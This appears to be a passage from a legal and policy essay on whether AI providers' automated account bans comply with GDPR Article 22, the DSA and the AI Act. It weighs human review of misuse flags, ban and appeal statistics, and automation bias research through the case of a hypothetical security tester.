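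A second model can still help the human reviewer. It could search the conversation for evidence in the customer's favour, such as a mention of a contract, or explain what a piece of code does. Helbing argues that Article 22 doesn't cover systems that only supply background information and don't propose a decision. A model that recommends a ban has more influence. The EDPS argues that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume the process is automated and build in effective oversight.

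The provider could also let the second model dismiss flags on its own. This raises little difficulty under Article 22, because dismissing a flag does not harm the flagged customer.

### What if the reviewer reads only an AI-written summary?

A reviewer who sees only a model's summary of a case relies on the model's choice of which messages matter and how to describe them. He may have full authority to reject a ban but see no reason to, because the summary leaves out the facts that would help the customer. This is another way an early automated step can determine a later human decision.

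A fluent summary may be more misleading than a bare number, since it appears to give reasons. The EDPS warns that simple explanations can make people rely too much on a system, and cites an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments less accurately after reading easy explanations of wrong advice. The AP's guidance on anchoring supports this concern. If the first sentence of a summary says that a customer "attempted to develop malware", the reviewer will probably read the rest as evidence of guilt.

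Anthropic's staff found that 96% of summaries of single exchanges were accurate enough to determine harm. At that rate, about 40 summaries in 1,000 would still not be accurate enough, and a reviewer without the originals could not tell which. The error rate may also be higher in ambiguous cases like the tester's, where one sentence about a client's permission can change the meaning of the whole conversation.

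Summaries are much less of a problem when they lead the reviewer to the evidence. In the system Sumers and colleagues describe, a reviewer could clear someone based on the model's report alone, but had to look at the cited exchanges and a random sample of others before acting against anyone. The random sample is important because the model may cite only the exchanges that support its conclusion.

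Reading a conversation also intrudes on the customer's privacy. The EDPS recommends hiding sensitive data that the reviewer does not need, so a provider could mask names and medical details and still show the messages that led to the flag. Human review is harder when the provider has promised that no employee will read the customer's prompts. The provider could ask her to release the conversation for review, but unless she agrees, it cannot claim that an employee weighed the evidence.

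### Ninety seconds, a score and a summary

Suppose the tester's account receives a misuse score of 0.94. A language model writes a summary stating that she asked for working attack code, rephrased her request after a refusal and asked how to avoid detection. An employee has ninety seconds to confirm or reject a permanent ban based on the score and the summary. He cannot open the conversation, in which she had pasted her client's written permission and explained that the client wanted to test its alarm system.

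| Test | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can he change the outcome? | Passes in part: he can reject the ban but not choose a milder sanction |
| Competence | Could he decide the case without the software? | Passes if he understands security testing and the software's weaknesses |
| Information | Does he have all the relevant facts? | Fails: he sees neither the permission nor her explanation |
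| Time | Is ninety seconds enough for this kind of decision? | Fails, because her intent is in doubt |
| Independence | Can he form his own view of the evidence? | Fails: everything he reads comes from the software |
| Records | Can the provider show his reasons and how often he disagrees? | Depends on the log; a click and a time are not enough |

The ban would probably count as solely automated. The Working Party treats a decision as human when a person reviews the automated recommendation and takes account of other factors, but this employee has no other factors to consider. The provider's best defence is that the employee has real power to reject bans and sometimes uses it. If he rejects 3% of proposed bans, that proves he is allowed to disagree, but he may be rejecting the bans with badly written summaries instead of the wrong bans.

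More time alone would not help him, since he has nothing else to read, and letting him open the conversation but keeping the limit at ninety seconds would help only a little. At 240 words a minute, he could read 360 words in that time, while a 6,000-word conversation would take 25 minutes. The provider could shorten the reading by showing him the flagged messages with the exchanges around them and a search function. He would also need to be able to ask the tester a question and wait for her answer before deciding on the ban.

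Ninety seconds of review can be enough when the software's mistake is clear from the summary. For example, an employee who reads in the summary that the "attack" was a scene in a crime novel can reject the ban without reading the novel.

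## Does human review work at the scale of AI services?

An employee who needs 25 minutes to read a conversation properly can review about 19 in an eight-hour day. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) contains the first figures in this series, which now covers two years.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals |
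|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These totals include accounts that Anthropic closed for breaching its consumer or commercial terms, or its policy on the regions where it offers Claude, as well as accounts closed for misuse. In its reports for 2024 and early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only the usage policy as a ground for bans, so part of the later increase may come from counting more kinds of ban. Anthropic does not break down the totals by ground or region. Its separate EU report covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA, so it does not give the European share.

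### What can reversals tell us about wrongful bans?

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed about four bans for every 1,000 it imposed. This low rate doesn't show that the remaining bans were correct, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of the people who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, but others may have missed the notice, opened a new account or moved to a competitor.

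If the only mistakes were the 42,000 bans that Anthropic reversed, the error rate was 0.4%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, about 1.2 million bans were mistakes. The second estimate is probably far too high, because an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts. Both estimates also depend on Anthropic having decided the appeals correctly.

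It is also unclear why the share of successful appeals tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or become more generous on appeal. A random sample of bans would be much better evidence of how many are wrongful than appeals are. Suppose reviewers examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans without seeing the software's score and judged 2% of them wrong. The rate for all bans, judged by the same standard, would then probably be between 1% and 3%. At 25 minutes a case, the work would take ten people about a week.

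OpenAI publishes less about this. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. In its EU data for 2025, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, so readers cannot tell from the number of suspensions how many people lost access. For 2024, OpenAI reported that a new version of its moderation model did 42% better on an internal test, but that figure does not measure how many of the model's flags were wrong.

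Appeals succeed more often on social media. According to the European Commission, EU users have challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems under the Digital Services Act, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. The comparison is rough because those decisions include removed posts as well as closed accounts.

### How many reviewers would a provider need?

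If an employee spent five minutes on each ban, reviewing 11.4 million bans would take 950,000 hours, or about 5,250 hours a day over the 181 days from January to June. That would require 656 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week, or about 920 people working five days a week, without allowing for holidays or sick leave.

Anthropic would need 197 reviewers working every day if each case took ninety seconds, and about 3,280 if each took 25 minutes. Ninety seconds was too short to judge the case of the security tester in Lyon.

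Hiring 656 reviewers would be expensive but possible for a large company, and a provider could manage with fewer. Article 22 does not require a human decision on bans that have no significant effect on a person. A reviewer who finds that one spammer controls a hundred accounts can decide on all of them together. If a tenth of Anthropic's bans fell on people in the EU, 66 reviewers could spend five minutes on each of those bans. Meta's objection that people can check only a small fraction of billions of moderation decisions is therefore weaker for AI providers, at least at their current size.

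OpenAI filed 126,597 child safety reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. If its moderators still check suspected abuse images before the company reports them, as they did in 2024, this suggests that people can check hundreds of serious cases a day. But a moderator can usually judge a picture faster than a long conversation about computer code.

Reviewing only the appeals would take much less work, but it would leave the original bans automated. Even at 25 minutes each, 398,000 appeals would take about 115 people to review.

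### Why can an accurate detector be wrong most of the time?

If people review flags before any ban, they must also review all the flags that should not lead to one. Suppose 1,000 of a service's million accounts belong to people who misuse it. A detector that catches 99% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else produces 990 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Only 9% of the flagged customers have misused the service because, as with the scanning of conversations, the innocent far outnumber the guilty.

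Even when good reviewers check every case, more than half of the resulting bans can be wrong. Suppose the reviewers clear nine out of ten of the innocent customers whose cases they see and confirm 95% of the misusers. The provider then bans about 940 misusers and 999 innocent people.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured this effect on the social network Bluesky. They labelled 4,000 posts by hand and had several AI models classify the same posts under Bluesky's rules. Among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, 2.7% broke the rules. The best model, a version of Gemini 3.5, found two-thirds of those, but only 55% of its flags were correct. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, most of which did break the rules, 88% of its flags were correct.

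Bluesky's own system, which combines software and human moderators, flagged no harmless posts in the random sample but caught only 12% of the harmful posts. An AI provider faces the same trade-off between missing misuse and falsely accusing users.

### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

The available experiments did not involve staff who ban AI customers, so their results apply only by analogy. The closest is *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), in which 450 people in Germany had to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the provision of German law that each post violated. One group saw a single AI recommendation with a short explanation, another saw AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third worked without AI. Each person with AI help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong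 advice on another.

When the AI was wrong, 46% of the people who saw a single recommendation still chose the right provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. This gap appeared even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments in both versions. When the AI was right, the two groups did about equally well, at 87% and 82%. Single recommendations did the most harm when the wrong answer was plausible, such as incitement to crime instead of hate speech. A false accusation against the tester would be plausible in the same way, because she did ask for attack code.

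If reviewers in the example of a million accounts missed false flags at these rates, showing them a single recommendation would lead to about 5,400 wrongful bans, and showing them arguments on both sides would lead to about 2,600. These numbers are only illustrative, because choosing a legal provision differs from deciding whether someone is guilty, and the participants were not trained moderators. A typical participant also took about half a minute longer when shown both sides. Over 11.4 million bans, that extra time would require about 70 more reviewers working every day.

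Showing people arguments on both sides did not make them more lenient. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw a single recommendation. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think that a reviewer who understands the tester's case better will also choose a milder sanction.

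The effort required to disagree with software also affects how well people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emission figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure when they marked one as wrong corrected fewer mistakes. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. So if a reviewer can confirm a ban with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the provider should expect more wrongful bans. This supports Helbing's suggestion that reviewers should also have to justify agreeing with the software.

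Both of these studies recruited participants online. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals instead. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants for a job or a loan. Each participant judged 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans.

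The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. Participants in that group still followed it about as often as the other group followed the fair advice, and their choices shifted against women and Italians.

Yet even when the AI clearly recommended one applicant, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more in the experiment by following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. They also found that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. An AI provider's reviewers could similarly reject many proposed bans and still approve unjustified ones.

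Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine that did used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability for the result. A security specialist who answers for her decisions might therefore catch mistakes that Sekwenz's participants missed, though a provider would have to test this on its own staff.

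### Would an AI model judge more accurately?

If human reviewers are this unreliable, a provider might prefer to let a good model decide. Studies disagree on whether models are more accurate than human reviewers, partly because they have compared models with very different kinds of human review.

Professional reviewers clearly outperformed six AI models on a set of 1,500 videos in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. They used F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations found, where 1 is a perfect score. The professionals scored 0.98 and the best models 0.91. About 2% of the professionals' flags were wrong, compared with 16% for one of the two best models.

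But the experiment favoured the professionals, because a senior colleague at the same company decided which of their answers were correct. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, are also old by now. The human reviews cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, while the cheaper of the two best models cost $28, or about 2 cents a video. A customer's history usually takes longer to review than a one-minute video.

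Majumdar and colleagues compared newer models with Bluesky's own moderation. On the random posts, the best model scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22. The researchers also selected 1,000 posts that resembled harmful ones but that Bluesky had left alone. They judged 35% of these harmful, and the best model found 87% of the harmful ones. This is a good argument for AI adjudicators, since a customer's alternative may be a hurried employee or no review at all. But the results mainly show that Bluesky missed harmful posts. Someone facing a ban cares more about false accusations, and Bluesky's system made none in the random sample.

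When Majumdar and colleagues added the exact scope of each prohibition and its exceptions to the instructions, the share of posts that the models flagged fell by roughly half. An AI provider could cheaply reduce false flags in the same way, for example by telling the model how to treat commissioned security tests. A specialised safety model designed to recognise harmful content did much worse than the general model it was based on, scoring 0.14 against 0.44.

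Models are more consistent than people. At least 95% of their decisions stayed the same when Majumdar and colleagues gave them more or less detailed rules. People also have their own biases. *Power Echoes* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants moderated conflicts between parties of unequal power. Without AI suggestions, moderators leaned toward the more powerful side in five ways. AI suggestions reduced most of these biases but strengthened or introduced a few others.

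Consistency helps only if the model's judgments are correct. A model that misclassifies commissioned security tests as crime will recommend a ban for every tester who asks for help with one. Human reviewers would probably disagree about some of these cases, which would at least give the provider a reason to recheck them.

Adding a second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the example of a million accounts, suppose a second detector had the same error rates as the first but erred on unrelated cases. The accounts flagged by both would include 980 misusers and only about 100 innocent customers, a better result than the human reviewers achieved. But models often fail on the same cases. All six models that Levi and colleagues tested classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Two models that read the tester's request but not her client's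 permission may well both make the same mistake.

### Does human review make a bad system look acceptable?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight these documents require. Green argues that requiring it can do harm, because it gives the public a false sense of security and leads governments to adopt faulty systems they might otherwise have rejected.

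European regulators consider human involvement meaningful when reviewers can overrule the software, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant facts. Green's evidence challenges much of this. American judges who could overrule risk assessments often did so to detain people recommended for release. Explanations of a system can make people trust its wrong advice more, and even after training, people tend to focus on whatever the software emphasises.

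Green also objects that human oversight shifts the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. An AI provider could similarly blame a wrongful ban on the employee who had ninety seconds to approve it, rather than on the managers who set the time limit.

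This criticism is strong against a system that sends thousands of doubtful flags to hurried reviewers, but less convincing against a careful review of a single ban. Much of Green's evidence comes from predictions that a judge cannot check at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A misuse decision is mostly about something that has already happened, so a reviewer can open the tester's conversation, read her client's permission and ask her about it. The 42,000 reversals at Anthropic also suggest that a second review can find mistakes, at least when the customer has had a chance to explain.

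Green accepts that better design might improve human oversight, for example if people record their own view before they see the algorithm's output. But he wants institutions to prove that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to publish the evidence for democratic approval. A private company has no electorate, but it could still publish how many false flags, planted as a test, its reviewers catch. A supervisory authority could ask for the same evidence when it examines a provider's impact assessment.

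Green agrees with the EDPS that organisations should not rely on an algorithm that needs frequent human correction. The example of a million accounts supports this. If the detector wrongly flagged one innocent customer in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, it would produce about 1,000 false flags instead of 9,990. The same reviewers would approve about 100 wrongful bans instead of 999, and they would have more time for each case because they would have less than a fifth as many to read.

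A provider can also have people review only the cases that the model is likely to get wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a method that estimates when a language model's moderation decision will be mistaken and weighs the cost of an error against the cost of human review. The method gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than existing measures of a model's uncertainty. Selecting cases this way is probably a better use of reviewers' time than giving everyone five minutes, and it could bring the tester's case to someone who understands security work. But if the model alone decides on a ban with significant effects, the ban still needs an exception under Article 22(2).

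## When may a ban be fully automated?

Under Article 22(2), software alone may impose a ban with significant effects only if the ban is necessary for a contract with the customer, a law authorises it, or the customer has explicitly consented to it. None of these exceptions fits a permanent ban on a paying customer well. The contract exception may cover a short emergency suspension, and the DSA may authorise some automated decisions that follow a complaint about illegal content.

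Article 22(2) does not include legitimate interests, the ground on which providers can usually scan conversations. So a provider can lawfully use software to flag the security tester in Lyon and still have no right to let the software ban her by itself.

### Could the provider simply hire reviewers?

To use the contract exception, a provider must show that the ban is necessary for the contract and that it is necessary for software to decide alone.

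On the first point, the provider would argue that the tester accepted the usage rules when she signed up, so enforcing them is part of performing the contract. *Meta Platforms* makes this argument difficult because it applied an "indispensable" test to similar words in Article 6. The tester pays for answers, and a ban stops her from getting them. In its 2019 guidance on online services, the EDPB similarly thought that fraud prevention was likely to go beyond what a contract with the customer requires. Still, every contract needs some way to end, and a court could treat closing an account for a serious breach as part of performing the contract.

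The provider would then have to justify leaving people out of the decision. The Article 29 Working Party wrote that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But it accepted that a large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. Its example was an employer who receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and uses software to remove the irrelevant ones. A provider that bans millions of accounts would rely on that passage.

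The comparison is imperfect. Software can easily tell that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence, but deciding whether the tester meant to commit a crime takes judgement. Every paying customer also brings in money that could help pay for a reviewer, while the employer earns nothing from most applicants.

The cost would be modest for a large company. Having 66 reviewers at work every day, enough to check a tenth of Anthropic's bans, would require about 92 employees on five-day weeks. If each cost €60,000 a year, the company would pay about €5.5 million. A start-up with three employees could argue more convincingly that it has no choice but to automate its bans. However, many of those bans would probably affect barely used free accounts, and Article 22 may not cover such bans at all.

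Speed is a better argument than cost for the necessity of a fully automated ban. Under the final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, a less intrusive alternative defeats a claim of necessity only if it works "just as effectively". The same reasoning can apply to Article 22. If someone is using an account to defraud hundreds of victims, human review three hours later is less effective than software that acts at once.

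But this justifies only what has to happen in those three hours, such as blocking the tester's dangerous replies or suspending the fraudster's account. In both cases, the permanent ban can wait until an employee has read the file. The contract exception could therefore support an automatic suspension that ends or goes to a reviewer within hours. It gives much weaker support to a ban that stays in place until the customer complains.

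The exception also covers decisions necessary for *entering into* a contract, which matters when a banned person tries to sign up again. Suppose software recognises the payment card and refuses the new account. If an employee confirmed the first ban after reading the evidence, little is left to judge except whether this is the same person. If software imposed the first ban too, the refusal repeats any mistake in it, and the provider's legal case is no stronger than it was for that ban.

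### Is accepting the terms of service enough?

Accepting terms of service is not explicit consent to automated bans. Under Article 7 of the GDPR, a company that asks for consent in a document that also covers other matters must make the request clearly distinguishable from the rest. Explicit consent also requires an express statement about the particular thing the person agrees to. A customer who clicks "I accept" under long terms of service has agreed to a contract and knows at most that the company may close accounts.

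A provider could instead show a separate box with the words "I agree that software may close my account without a person reviewing the decision". The wording would be clear enough, but the customer must also be free to refuse. In *Meta Platforms*, the CJEU held that if the contract does not require certain processing, users must be able to refuse it without giving up the service entirely. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Under this rule, a customer who leaves the box empty must still get the chatbot, and a person must decide before the provider bans her.

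A provider that relied on the words about a fee to charge extra for human review would have to show that the fee was necessary and appropriate. That would be hard if a review costs the provider a few euros and most customers never need one. Regulators would also ask whether people who could not afford the fee really had a choice.

Even valid consent would be of little use, because the customer can withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it. Withdrawal would not undo an earlier ban, but someone planning a fraud would refuse consent from the start or withdraw it before beginning. The provider would then have consent to automated bans only from customers who never expected to be banned. An employer that signs a contract for a business account also cannot consent on behalf of its staff.

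### What the EDPB changed in September 2026

The remaining exception requires an EU or national law that applies to the provider, authorises the automated decision and contains suitable safeguards. German law, for example, allows an insurer to decide certain claims automatically by applying binding scales of medical fees, and a customer whose claim is not granted in full can ask for human intervention. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU added that an authorising law must respect the GDPR's general principles and its rules on lawful bases. The safeguards must include at least the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.

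The DSA has no provision as direct as the German one. Article 16 requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to let people report illegal content. Providers must handle these notices diligently and objectively, and must tell the sender if they used automated means to process the notice or decide on it. This disclosure duty implies that some providers will automate these decisions, but the DSA does not expressly permit them to.

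The EDPB was willing to treat this as authorisation even before September 2026. Its 2025 draft described the DSA's notice mechanism, in a subordinate clause, as a case in which the law authorises automated decisions and lays down safeguards. The EDPB reports that after the consultation it recognised content moderation as a substantial public interest and confirmed that the DSA provides suitable safeguards. Recognising the public interest is the larger change. It matters mainly for sensitive data, which even an authorised automated decision may use only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

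During the consultation, Meta warned that the draft could turn the GDPR into a "general restriction on any algorithmic processing". The final position is workable for platforms dealing with reported illegal posts, but AI providers would have to extend it in several ways to cover an automatic ban.

### Does it cover breaches of a provider's own rules?

The EDPB's change probably does not cover conduct that breaks a provider's terms but no law. Article 16 concerns notices of illegal content, which the DSA defines as information that does not comply with EU law or with national law consistent with EU law.

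Providers have a serious argument for a wider reading. The EDPB's report refers to "content moderation", which the DSA defines to include action against material that breaches a company's terms, up to closing the user's account. Article 14 of the DSA also requires providers to describe in their terms any algorithmic decision-making they use for moderation. Providers can argue that the legislature would not have required this description if the GDPR prohibited the practice.

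Wünschelbaum's *Without Prejudice to What?* gives a further reason not to insist on a single express clause, which is that the CJEU looks at how a rule works more than at its form. A measure is "provided for by law" if people can find it and foresee how it applies, and the court has accepted national case law as part of a legal basis. A provider could try to establish its authorisation by combining Articles 14 and 16 with the DSA's safeguards.

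This argument fails because requiring companies to disclose automated moderation does not make that moderation lawful. The disclosure rule is useful even if some automated moderation is unlawful, and much of it has too little effect on anyone for Article 22 to apply. The DSA also applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR. Wünschelbaum reads such clauses to mean that the GDPR remains the framework for judging what other digital laws require, and the EDPB likewise wrote in its draft that the DSA is not a more specific law that overrides the GDPR.

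If the DSA authorised automated bans for any breach of a provider's terms, each company could widen the exception by adding a rule to its terms. Article 22 would then restrict only companies that had not done so. It would also be odd to find a substantial public interest in a rule that stops customers from using a chatbot's answers to train a rival model.

In the tester's case, the provider could argue that its software reasonably suspected a crime, even if her request turns out to be legal. But the Article 16 process starts when someone submits a notice explaining why the material is illegal, and nobody submitted one about her.

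Even for illegal content, banning a person is legally different from removing their post. Article 23 of the DSA lets online platforms suspend people who frequently post clearly illegal material, but platforms must warn them first, assess each case individually and limit the suspension to a reasonable period. In its 2025 draft, the EDPB welcomed these safeguards because they would help to avoid automated decisions. A provider can therefore hardly cite the DSA as authority for an automated permanent ban without warning.

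### Are chatbots within the DSA at all?

A law can authorise a provider's decisions only if it applies to that provider. The DSA covers search engines and intermediaries that transmit, cache or store information for others. Chatbots only partly fit these categories.

ChatGPT's position is the clearest, though still unsettled. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to fundamental rights, minors and public security.

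Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that ChatGPT falls into this category because of its search function. That function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but they are only part of ChatGPT's audience there, and many conversations never search the web. The Commission therefore calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Its decision does not appear to separate the functions, and Vermeulen and Lemoine think it remains to be seen whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of the search engine.

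The designation would make OpenAI examine how its bans affect customers, but it would not authorise any of those bans. It would require OpenAI to assess risks, submit to audits and give researchers data. The EDPB based its position on the notice procedure in Article 16, which applies to hosting services.

So a provider that wants to rely on the EDPB's change has to show that its chatbot is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse's argument that ChatGPT hosts what users type would help OpenAI do this, though it also brings more duties. The argument is strongest for stored files, saved conversations and custom GPTs in the public store. It is weaker for the model's answers, because OpenAI's own software generated them.

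A provider that wins this argument may still lack the required safeguards. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints, but only at online platforms, which spread information to the public at a user's request. A private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public, so the service may be a host and not a platform. In that case, the DSA does not give the banned customer the human intervention that the CJEU demanded in the SCHUFA case. The EDPB refers only to Article 16(6) of the DSA for the safeguards, and it is doubtful whether the CJEU would find that enough. A provider could offer human review voluntarily, but Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR requires the law itself to lay down the safeguards.

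Model APIs are harder still to fit into the DSA. When the French software firm's app sends a request to a model, the model turns the text into something new and returns it. The provider is not passing on a message, and it is not storing one unless it keeps a copy. A provider that keeps a copy for abuse monitoring does so for its own purposes, not because the customer asked for storage. The CJEU has not decided whether an API can be an intermediary service, but a provider would have difficulty arguing that its API is one.

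| Decision taken by software alone | Does the EDPB's change help? |
|---|---|
| A social network removes a post after a notice of illegal content | Yes, this is the situation it addresses |
| A chatbot provider removes an illegal custom bot from its public store after a notice | Probably |
| A chatbot provider bans the customer who made that bot | Doubtful, because the notice concerns the bot and the ban affects the person |
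| A chatbot provider bans the tester after its own classifier flags her | Very unlikely |
| A provider cuts off a developer's access to its API | Very unlikely |

### The AI Act and the recital on fraud

The AI Act is a more natural place to look for authority because it applies directly to companies that make AI models. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The EU's code of practice for these companies lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the possible measures. A provider could argue that it must remove dangerous users to comply.

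The AI Act leaves the choice of measures to the provider. Article 55 does not mention bans, who should decide on them or how a customer could contest one. In its discussion of legal obligations as a lawful basis, the EDPB wrote that a law must indicate the circumstances and conditions in which it permits a use of personal data. Article 55's general duty to reduce risk does not specify these for automated bans. Article 2(7) also leaves the GDPR intact.

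A provider can comply with both laws. Software can immediately refuse a request for help with a biological weapon, and cases that serious should be rare enough for an employee to decide the same day whether to ban the account.

Under Recital 71 of the GDPR, a law may expressly authorise automated decisions for monitoring and preventing fraud and tax evasion, and for ensuring "the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller". That last purpose could describe misuse enforcement. But the authorisation must come from such a law, because a recital helps to interpret the GDPR and cannot grant a permission that the articles do not contain.

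EU rules specifically require payment companies to run software that looks for unauthorised payments, so a bank has at least a starting point for arguing that the law authorises it to stop a suspicious transfer. AI providers have no comparable rule on account misuse. The EDPB's new guidelines on legitimate interests do not supply one either, because they discuss fraud prevention and information security only as reasons for processing personal data under Article 6.

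A member state could pass a law that authorises automated bans for specified kinds of serious misuse and gives customers a right to human review. Such a law must still be proportionate, so the state would have to explain why a person could not decide first.

### What protection remains when an exception applies?

A provider that relies on contract or consent still has to follow Article 22(3), which gives the banned customer the right to have a person review the decision, to explain her side and to contest the result. This review has to be as meaningful as one before a ban, and the Working Party says it should also cover anything the customer adds.

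A provider that uses an exception can therefore skip the review before a ban, but must still review the ban if the customer appeals. This can cut its work considerably, since only a small share of banned customers appeal. But the software's decision is final for customers who don't appeal, so the provider has even more reason to check a random sample of its bans.

Enforcing some misuse rules also triggers Article 22(4), the stricter rule for sensitive data, which applies whichever exception the provider uses. If a user asks which dose of a medicine is fatal and the software infers that he is suicidal and closes his account, the decision is based on information about his health. A ban for extremist statements may be based on political opinions. The EDPB recognises content moderation as a substantial public interest, which helps a platform that acts on a notice of illegal extremist content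 but hardly helps a chatbot provider that closes an account because someone seems ill.

Malware enforcement can involve health data, though it looks safer because asking for attack code reveals nothing about health or politics. Suppose the tester told the chatbot last month that she has epilepsy, and a language model processes her whole history before recommending a ban. The provider may be unable to prove that the epilepsy played no part, since a model's stated reasons are not a reliable record of what influenced its output. The provider could avoid the problem by giving the model only the flagged exchanges and the messages around them, with medical details removed.

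Suspicions of crime are not sensitive data under Article 22(4), which refers only to the categories in Article 9. Article 10 separately restricts the processing of data about offences.

Under recital 71, automated decisions with significant effects should not concern a child. The Working Party accepted that such a decision may sometimes be necessary, for example to protect a child's welfare. This exception might apply if a provider automatically closes a teenager's account to stop contact with an abuser, but it would not apply if the provider closes the account because he asked how to cheat in a video game.

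### Will the EU relax Article 22?

In November 2025, the Commission tried to make automated decisions easier as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The proposal would have reworded it to state that companies may take such decisions in the same three cases as before. The rules on safeguards and sensitive data would have stayed in place.

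The change in wording would have made little difference by itself, because a rule that allows automated decisions in only three cases still prohibits them in all others. The more important change was a clause that would have let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision, so a provider would no longer have had to explain why it had not hired reviewers.

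The tester might still have won under that text, because the provider would have had to show that banning her was necessary for the contract, and *Meta Platforms* would still have made that difficult. But the case would no longer have involved the argument about volume, which is now one of the provider's main weaknesses.

The proposal lost support among the member states, and the Council's compromise text of February 2026 dropped the change to Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the data protection part of the package on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists the position's main GDPR points as keeping the present definition of personal data, setting standards for replacing names with codes, and easing the use of personal data to train AI models. The list includes no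 change to Article 22, so the Council's position probably still omits it.

Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the agreement, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of Parliament had proposed to the GDPR and the rules on electronic privacy. Parliament could still restore the Commission's wording and then try to persuade the Council to accept it.

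A separate part of the reform, on the AI Act, moved faster, and Parliament approved it in June 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) describes it as keeping that law's main provisions. For now, a provider planning its enforcement for 2027 has to work with Article 22 of the GDPR as it stands.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may let software make most kinds of significant decision alone, on any ordinary lawful basis, if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

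| | GDPR today | Commission's 2025 proposal | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When may software decide alone? | Only under one of three exceptions | Only in the same three cases | In most cases, with safeguards |
| Does it matter that a person could have decided? | Yes, when the company relies on a contract | No | No |
| Could legitimate interests be enough? | No | No | Usually, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
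| Can the customer ask for a human afterwards? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

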